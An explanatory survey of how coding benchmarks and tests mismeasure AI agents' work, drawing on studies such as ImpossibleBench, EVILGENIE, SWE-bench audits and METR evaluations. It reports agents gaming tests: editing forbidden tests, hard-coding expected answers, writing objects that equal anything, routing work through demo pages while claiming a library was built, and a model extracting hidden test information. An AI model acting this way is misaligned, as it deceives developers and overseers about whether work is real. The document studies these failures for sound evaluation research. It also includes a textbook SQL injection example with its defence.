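Most of the SpecBench gap seems to come from features that fail to work together or miss edge cases. The researchers found many of these when they inspected the programs, and few deliberate exploits. Stronger models also have smaller gaps, which would be surprising if exploits caused most of the gap, because a stronger model should be at least as good at finding them.

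The researchers also tried adding visible tests that combined features. This should help an agent that can build a coherent program but has had no reason to. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely moved on several others, probably because the agents lacked the ability more than the incentive.

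The term "reward hacking" fits worst for a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using a large collection of test programs for GCC. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the extra failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one with a "break" statement outside any loop. The GCC collection tests whether valid programs run correctly, but not whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking too, but "blind spot" would be a better name, since nobody had optimised the compiler against SpecBench and the missing checks are enough to explain the result.

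An earlier study by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, reports a similar problem. Agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran alone, and the researchers then measured how fast a whole model trained with it. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel got faster but training did not. On a set of optimisation puzzles, the score improved on the visible test instances but not on the full set in 46.8% of all cases. For kernels, the gap between apparent and real success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

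These figures are good evidence that the proxy became less informative as the search went on, but weaker evidence of cheating, because a real speedup can be too small to detect. If an operation takes 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by 1%, which ordinary variation between measurements can hide. The researchers also tried having the model review its own history for signs of exploitation. Two versions cut the rate on kernels from 78.5% to about 60%, and two others did not help. On the puzzles, one version raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

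Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, separated the cases by reading the programs. They gave three agents 154 hard contest problems and let them see and edit most of the test cases, but kept up to ten per problem hidden. A person reviewed any program that failed only held-out tests or was flagged by a model judge or a check for edited files. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks, three used partial methods that happened to work on the visible tests, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case.

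Five of the seven hacks came from nine problems whose descriptions and tests disagreed. In one of these problems, the program must return any pair of numbers that meets a condition. For one input, any positive number paired with 1 is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass without copying the expected answer, so tests that reject correct answers can lead agents to hack. On the other 145 problems, there were two hacks, while four honest programs failed only the held-out tests.

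The held-out tests also missed some faulty programs. Three of Claude Code's partial methods passed every test because the test cases covered the problem poorly. GPT-5, as judge, was given only the problem and the finished program. On the 145 ordinary problems, it wrongly flagged one program as a hack and caught every hack the researchers knew of, though they did not read every program it cleared. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little to the judge.

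That holds for catching hacks in short contest programs. But a company that has ordered a database mainly wants to know whether its queries work, and a judge's opinion of the agent's intentions can't establish that. Judges also do worse on larger code bases. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that model monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on tasks from SWE-bench.

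### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* identifies shortcuts more cleanly by altering tests so that they contradict the specification. For instance, a test might require a function that recognises prime numbers to report that 7 is not prime. A program that follows the specification fails, so every pass reveals a shortcut. The researchers told models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. GPT-5 still passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer had been changed, but only 2.9% of contest problems altered in the same way.

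Some models mostly edited the tests. Others wrote objects that compare as equal to anything, or functions that count their calls and change their output accordingly. Gabor and colleagues object that a good programmer should often correct a wrong test. That is fair for ordinary work, but here the instructions forbade editing the tests, and the objection does not justify writing objects that equal everything.

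These models date from 2025, and the behaviour has since become less common but has not disappeared. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. This was lower than for any previous model.

Agents may turn to shortcuts mainly when honest work stops raising the score. The lookup-table compiler fits this pattern, since it came after a real compiler that passed only about half the visible tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on one set of SWE-bench tasks. On the same set, letting them stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

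### A working demo with an unused library

A program can also pass every test and still not be what the customer ordered. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table for web pages in a different programming framework, as a reusable library, a package of code that other programmers can build into their own applications. The existing table served as the specification, so there was no vague wording to misread. Because the 222 tests operated the new table in a browser, they ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library.

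The researchers, who work at Microsoft, ran GitHub Copilot 18 times, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They built real libraries, which afterwards passed 148 to 189 of the 222 tests. In the other twelve runs, the agents could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Eleven of those runs passed 221 or 222 tests.

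In seven of the twelve runs, however, the demo page used its own code for at least one of the four functions the researchers checked, which were selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating by keyboard. The library's version of that function was unused or missing. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the library's resizing code with code that does nothing. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one GPT-5.5 run, while 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude run whose demo used the library. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, and the agent reported the work as done in its final message.

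The task description asked for reusable building blocks in every run, and six of the twelve runs also had a prompt that described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Claude built proper libraries in all three of its runs with that prompt. GPT-5.5 did so in only one, where it never ran the tests, and that library passed 161 of them.

This comparison is more informative about the models' ability than the SpecBench gap, because the same models built real libraries when they had no tests to run. When they could run the tests, they earned points through the demo page and moved much of the work there. One GPT-5.5 run recorded a plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. But the agents' final messages describe libraries that do not exist, which could instead mean that they did not notice the difference. Ma and colleagues find support for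 both readings. Their 18 runs on one task cannot show how common the problem is. The tests also did some good, since the libraries built without them lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours.

### Keeping some tests back

Developers can hide some tests from the agent and use them to judge its finished work. The software company StrongDM arrived at this approach through an experiment in which no code was written by hand. Its agents began to pass narrow tests with "return true", which gives the same answer whatever the input. The company now writes descriptions of how a user would use the software and often stores them outside the code base, where agents cannot rewrite them to match the code.

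In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex improve a real product, a program that takes a faulty automatic transcript of a Quran recitation, identifies the verses and divides the transcript by verse. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour to lower the program's error score on 258 recordings. Codex reached an average of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But each Codex program had 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, including answers to individual recordings, while Claude Code's programs had none. The testing script had printed the expected verses after each failure, so the answers were easy to copy.

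For a second round, the researchers held back 107 recordings and told the agents they had done so. They also stopped printing expected answers and isolated the runs from one another, because one Codex run had read another agent's unfinished solution through their shared version history. The hard-coded answers disappeared, but since the researchers made all four changes at once, the experiment cannot show how much the held-out recordings contributed.

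Codex generalised well. On the held-out recordings, its average error in identifying and dividing verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. Its overall average was worse because one run mistook ordinary speech for recitation, and only two held-out recordings tested for that. The best program scored 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built one it replaced in production. Codex's last improvements on the visible recordings apparently neither helped nor harmed its results on the held-out ones, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law.

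Hiding every test makes it harder for agents to find their mistakes, because they learn from test failures. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, though an agent could still write code for particular test inputs.

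Held-out tests also become less independent as developers use them. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a method in which, once a system is in production, any hidden test that fails becomes visible so that the agent can fix the fault. This is sensible, but the test is then no longer independent evidence, and the developer needs a new one. Held-out tests lose their independence more slowly when someone compares many versions by their held-out scores and keeps the best, as Askarbekuly and colleagues did when they chose which program to deploy.

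Agents could write the replacement tests, but not yet reliably. *TestPrism* (2026) compared coding agents on 300 test-writing tasks and found that five of the six leading set-ups were better at rejecting defective programs than at accepting valid alternatives. Their tests would therefore reject some correct programs. If an agent could later see such a test, it would have the same reason to copy the expected answer as in the faulty contest problems.

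The content of held-out tests matters as much as their secrecy. SpecBench's tests expose the disconnected database because they combine features, while more single-feature queries would probably have passed. Another 222 browser tests on the data table's same demo page might have found nothing wrong, but trying to build a small new application with the library would have exposed the missing parts immediately.

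## Why coding benchmarks stop measuring coding ability

Test scores also determine how models rank. Developers include benchmark scores in launch announcements and customers use them to choose a model, so companies have good reason to raise their scores. In the best-documented case of what can follow, OpenAI endorsed two versions of SWE-bench in turn and had abandoned both by July 2026.

### From a GitHub issue to a score

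Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *SWE-bench* (2023), using 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) that the project's maintainers resolved by accepting a pull request. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It has to write a patch (a set of edits to that code) without seeing the tests.

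Two groups of tests then check the patch. Tests in the first group failed on the old code and passed after the human fix, so they show whether the patch solves the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the patch breaks anything else. A model's score is the percentage of problems for which its patch passes every test in both groups. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, scored 1.96%.

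The method takes little work because the maintainers had already written the issues and tests. But they had written them for each other, so some issues left out details that the tests required, and some tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems in 2024, with three people checking each one. It kept 500 and published them that August as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of progress in AI coding.

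The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified covered only a small part of programming. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the benchmark's reviewers had expected 91% of the fixes to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half the problems came from one project, the web framework Django, and half dated from 2020 or earlier. A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. A custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

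### Faulty tests and remembered answers

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in half a year. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score. OpenAI selected the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

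At least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details of the original fix that a correct patch need not share. One issue, for example, is a request for a diagram-drawing tool to take account of the type labels in a program. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", which isn't mentioned in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things not requested in the issue. One of these tasks describes a single error in a mathematical function, but the original pull request had fixed three, and the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

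These 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 problems. Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5–10%, after inspecting 40 problems that none of five leading systems could solve and judging 14 of them invalid.

A fault rate of 16% matters little while models are weak. Suppose no model can pass the faulty tasks. A model that solves 20% of the sound tasks scores about 17%, and the faulty tasks account for about a fifth of its failures. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks scores just under 80%, and the faulty tasks account for about four-fifths of its failures. A perfect programmer would score fewer than five points higher. This resembles extremal Goodhart, since the score tracks ability well over most of its range but barely does so near the top.

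Models do pass some of the faulty tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a new Django setting called "edit_only", which the issue does not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the recollection that Django had added such a setting in version 4.1 or 4.2, and the remark that "hidden tests will check new behavior". The code in the task predates that release, so the model had information about the project's future that no programmer working at the time could have had. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months.

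This is an example of contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. To look for more of it, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the original human fix and let it change its approach after each answer. A second model labelled how much the answers revealed, and a further check on the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini recited the task's description and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

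OpenAI does not say for how many tasks it got a model to recite the fix, and a model that can recite a fix might have solved the task without remembering it. For example, the fix that Gemini recited changes the last symbol of a pattern for valid usernames, which a good model could easily work out. Memory helps most on tasks with narrow tests, because even a skilled programmer cannot work out a function name that the task does not state. On those tasks, a model that has seen the answer can beat a better programmer that has not. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

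### SWE-Bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent both contamination and faulty tests. To prevent contamination, they bought private code from start-ups and took public code only from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. They expected these terms to discourage companies from training on the code. The benchmark's 1,865 problems are divided into a public set of 731, a private set of 858 similar problems for detecting contamination later, and a commercial set of 276 from the start-ups. To address faulty tests, people rewrote the problem descriptions, listed the requirements that the tests enforce, and gave the function names that the tests depend on. The tasks are also larger, with original fixes averaging 107 lines across four files.

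Models did much worse on the commercial set. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Contamination could explain part of the difference, but the commercial code could also be harder, which is the explanation Deng and colleagues favour.

The licence gave SWE-Bench Pro only incomplete protection, since it does not hide code from a model. OpenAI's February tests found fewer and milder signs of contamination than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a whole fix from memory. But *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI attached a note about "evidence of memorization" to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score when it launched the model two months later. Agents could also find answers during the test itself. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific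 work, altered the official set-up so that agents could not look up the fix in a project's history, much as the Qwen team did for its training tasks.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting point depends on the set-up, since Deng and colleagues report 43.6% for the best model they tested. OpenAI published an audit of the public set in July 2026.

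An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran each task's tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers separately judged each task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks) and the second found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. As before, many tests were too strict or checked requirements that the description omitted. Some descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. This last fault was the main one in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review.

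OpenAI's numbers also imply that a model scoring 80.3% passed some broken tasks. It failed only 19.7% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least 10.3% of all tasks must be both broken and passed. The true figure is higher if the model failed any sound tasks. The minimum is 7.7% with the lower count of broken tasks and 14.4% with the higher count.

Tests that check too little explain only some of these passes. Even if the model passed every task with such tests, it must also have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks, depending on the review, whose main fault should make passing harder. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the project's style, which is a real skill, or it may have remembered them or found the answers somewhere. The score would be the same in each case. A score of 80.3% is also compatible with solving anywhere from 72% to 100% of the sound tasks.

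A score on the sound tasks alone would answer that last question. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI has not released its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark, so nobody outside the company can calculate that score. He proposes that every published leaderboard should come with a record of which tasks reviewers removed, what unstated requirements the tests contain and how the developers checked for leaks. Companies increasingly report results on their own secret benchmarks. Secrecy protects these from contamination, but outsiders can't check whether the tasks are any good.

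OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro but withdrew the recommendation five months later. It now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing models, instead of extracting them from old pull requests.

### Patches that pass and maintainers who refuse them

OpenAI's first audit mostly concerned tests that reject correct programs. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of the opposite error on SWE-bench Verified. METR examined whether maintainers would accept the patches that pass the tests.

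METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and either accepted each change or asked for revisions, giving a reason. METR did not tell them who had written each change, and asked them to overlook a lack of new tests.

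Maintainers disagree with one another, so a rejection does not always mean a patch is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24.2 percentage points below the automated score on average (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have entered the project. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, since these were already in their code. If that raised the 68%, the adjusted scores for the models are too low.

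Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models on quality. A benchmark that reports only passes would have shown a large advance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 and missed most of the improvement in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

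METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and the result depends heavily on a few individuals' standards. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, which had a single reviewer. Acceptance also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. Models have improved greatly since the newest one in the study, so the size of the gap in late 2026 is unknown.

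METR also found few false rejections. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. This need not contradict OpenAI's finding, because the two organisations examined different tasks and asked different questions. OpenAI chose the problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests. METR's problems came from a pilot and a later check in three projects, and METR did not choose them at random or for their difficulty. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, many of which may have been wrong for other reasons. With so few cases, METR's result is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole.

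Faulty tests cause scores to understate ability, most of all for the best models, while tests that ignore quality cause scores to overstate how much of the work a project could use. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Measuring tasks by the time people need

A percentage has a ceiling, and a good model soon approaches it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a measure without one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR, where the measure originated, pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times, then has each model attempt every task several times. It fits a curve to the results:

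P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon by how long tasks take people. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, as readers often assume, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The people are new to each task, so a two-hour task may take much less time for somebody who knows the project. Most of the tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, unlike much ordinary work. When METR applied the method to its maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon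 of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions.

The measure has no ceiling in principle, but it needs tasks near the model's limit. METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks in March, none longer than 30 hours, and by May it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Near that limit, small choices about the data have large effects. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to about 7 when METR left out the few tasks that are public. The horizon also fell, to 9 hours, when METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Better results lowered the score because occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length.

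The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for them. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The clearest failure came in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its preliminary submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

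| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. Counting an attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do a task it might have solved honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model for an answer it got by cheating. Discarding such attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. No statistical method can recover what the model would have done without the shortcut, so METR would have to close the loophole and run the task again. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

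One response is to use longer tasks. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with open-ended work that researchers score. Another benchmark, *SWE-Marathon* (2026), has 20 very long software tasks. When it appeared in June, leading agents solved fewer than 30% of them and tried to exploit the tests or the environment in 13.8% of attempts, even though its developers had already searched the tests for weaknesses.

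### Judgement by people and its price

Benchmark designers have also tried to make automatic grading more like human review. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents short requests like those a colleague might write, without the long list of requirements in SWE-Bench Pro. An AI agent then follows recipes from experts to write tests that fit each submitted solution. The benchmark also scores how well the code follows the project's conventions. Fitting the tests to each solution should reduce false rejections over function names, but the grader is now a model that can make mistakes.

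Other measures rely on human evaluators, who can accept an unexpected solution that a fixed test would reject. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often evaluators consider an AI agent's work on real freelance projects at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Disagreement among evaluators could hardly explain a rise of that size. Developers now quote this score in their launches too, so it will come under the same pressure as SWE-bench did.

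A high score on a broad measure does not guarantee work that a particular employer would accept. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, including the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of combined benchmark results.

Human judgement is expensive. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified required more than 800 reviews by engineers, and its audit of SWE-Bench Pro required another 1,430. OpenAI also recommends GDPval, a benchmark for which experts write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, but calls the approach "resource-intensive". If a company had maintainers review one patch from each of ten models for all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, at ten minutes per patch, the work would take about 1,200 hours, well over half a working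 year for one person. The company would have to pay the reviewers again for the next ten models. Software can test the same number of patches in a day or so.

Reviewing a sample of patches takes much less work than reviewing them all. In METR's study, four maintainers reviewed fewer than 350 pull requests, which was enough to measure the average gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates to within a few percentage points. A company could score every patch with tests and have people review a few hundred to estimate how far off the score is. It would need to repeat the review with each new generation of models, because a correction that fitted Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be wrong for a model that writes cleaner code or finds more shortcuts to passing the tests.

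## Faults found in AI-written code in use

Once a project accepts a change, people use the program in ways its tests did not cover, attackers look for weaknesses, and other programmers have to modify the code. The owners learn little from ordinary tests about how the program will handle untested inputs, whether it is secure, how easy it will be to change, or whether anyone on the team understands it.

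### Eighty-seven kinds of fault

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, catalogued faults from three sources. They searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for commits (saved sets of changes) with messages attributing a fault to an AI tool, for example "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They inspected all 914 matches by hand and kept 230. Many of the others had disappeared, were duplicates, or concerned something else, such as a bug that an AI tool had found. They also read 299 shared ChatGPT conversations in which the model appeared to apologise for a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who program with AI tools.

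The researchers listed 87 types of fault in eight groups. Fifty of the types do not appear in any of the five earlier catalogues they compared with theirs. Programs that did the wrong thing made up 38.8% of the cases. About a quarter were code that would not compile or run, which is a nuisance but usually obvious at once.

Wrong behaviour can stay hidden for longer. In one commit, a developer removed Copilot-written code that sorted the options in a poll alphabetically for no reason. A test with the options "no" and "yes" would have missed this, because they are already in alphabetical order. In another case, Copilot updated a script to download a newer version of a security library and invented the checksum, the number the script uses to verify the file. The script would have downloaded the right file and then rejected it. During one long conversation, ChatGPT added the functions a developer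 wanted, then deleted them while extending the program to handle more types of data.

The catalogue shows which kinds of fault occur, but not how common they are. The researchers could find a commit only if a developer had blamed the AI in writing, and most people fix bugs without doing so. The proportions also depend on the source. A fundamentally wrong approach to the problem appeared 54 times in the conversations but only 7 times in the commits, probably because developers rarely commit a program that visibly does the wrong thing. The researchers did not collect faults in human code for comparison, though eight of the 20 interviewees thought many AI faults resemble human ones.

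### A query that trusts its input

Security differs from other missing requirements because somebody may be searching for the input that breaks the program. Suppose a shop wants a page where staff can look up a customer by name. The program builds a database query by joining three pieces of text:

`"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

If someone types Baker, the database receives `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Baker'` and returns Baker's record. The program also works for Adams and Cole, and it returns nothing for a name that isn't in the database, so it passes every test of this kind.

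Now someone types `' OR '1'='1` into the name field. The query becomes:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

The first apostrophe ends the name early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row, and the database returns every customer's records. This attack is called SQL injection. The standard defence is to send the database a query with a placeholder, `WHERE name = ?`, and to send the name separately. The database then treats whatever the user types as a name.

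The safe and unsafe queries return the same results for Adams, Baker and Cole, so a reward based on those tests cannot favour the safe one. A tester who tried O'Brien would notice a problem, because the apostrophe would make the unsafe query invalid. But a careless repair that rejects every apostrophe would stop this attack and also prevent staff from finding O'Brien. A useful measurement therefore has to check function and security on the same program.

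### Scoring function and security together

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each task removes the vulnerable functions, the whole files containing them, or a larger part of the project. An AI agent must write the missing code from a description of what it should do, which doesn't mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the new code works and whether a known attack succeeds against it.

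Six leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best rate of code that both worked and resisted the attacks, at 25.1%. The researchers reran four of the models with one added sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
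|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder changed the share of working programs by no more than about three percentage points. Three of the models could evidently write defences that they left out unless someone asked for security. Even when asked, they still produced mostly insecure programs.

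In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports archives of text files. It used a loader that can create any kind of object a file specifies, which an attacker can exploit. The model wrote 33 checks of its own, and its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted loader and passed all the functional and security tests.

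The models did best on memory safety, which includes checking that a program does not write past the end of a list. In that category, 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure, compared with 0.7% for vulnerabilities that reveal information to the wrong people. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to where the defence comes from. A careful programmer adds a length check routinely, but the code of the customer page does not show whether a shop assistant may see home addresses. Some of these failures resemble those caused by unstated requirements in SWE-bench, and a human programmer would also have to ask what was required.

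Every task comes from a place where the original code had a vulnerability, and the researchers favoured difficult cases, so the 25.1% does not estimate how much ordinary AI-written code is secure. The researchers did not have human programmers attempt the tasks. The models' memory of the original projects may also have lowered the scores. When security experts examined failed attempts, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code, including the flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, such memory could raise a model's score, because the benchmark rewards the later fix.

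Results on short tasks are much better. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) reports tests on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks whose solutions average about ten lines. With a prompt that stressed security, Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure programs about 87% of the time. SecGent, the researchers' own system, raised this to 92.1% by looking up relevant entries in a public catalogue of weaknesses and writing tests from them. Four open models did worse with a plain prompt, and 29.2% of their working programs failed the security checks. A capable model can avoid many well-known flaws when the task is small and the prompt stresses security.

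### Comparing AI and human security

Programmers wrote database queries vulnerable to injection long before language models existed, so a high rate of flaws in AI code does not by itself mean that people would do better. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) points out that researchers have no standard method for comparing the security of AI-written and human-written code. Most large comparisons rely on static analysers, programs that look for suspicious patterns in code without running it.

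*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 302,600 AI-written commits, shows the limits of this method. The analysers reported 484,366 problems, of which 89.3% were "code smells", patterns that tend to make code harder to maintain. Of the traceable problems, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. One problem looked serious because Copilot ran a command through the operating system's shell, where hostile input can add further commands. But the command was fixed text, so there was no user input to exploit. Another was a real bug. Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the bug stayed in the project for more than three weeks. The study did not compare these commits with human-written ones, so the totals cannot show whether AI made the projects worse.

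*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 pairs of functions, each with a human version from a public project and an AI version written from the same description. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security warnings, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory themselves, the human versions had more of the high-severity warnings. Matching functions by description is a strength, but the human authors knew the surrounding project, while the models were given only a short description. The main comparison also used older models, such as DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. In a later check, code from Claude Opus 4.8 had security warnings on about a third of 600 tasks, which the researchers had drawn from a set known for producing faults.

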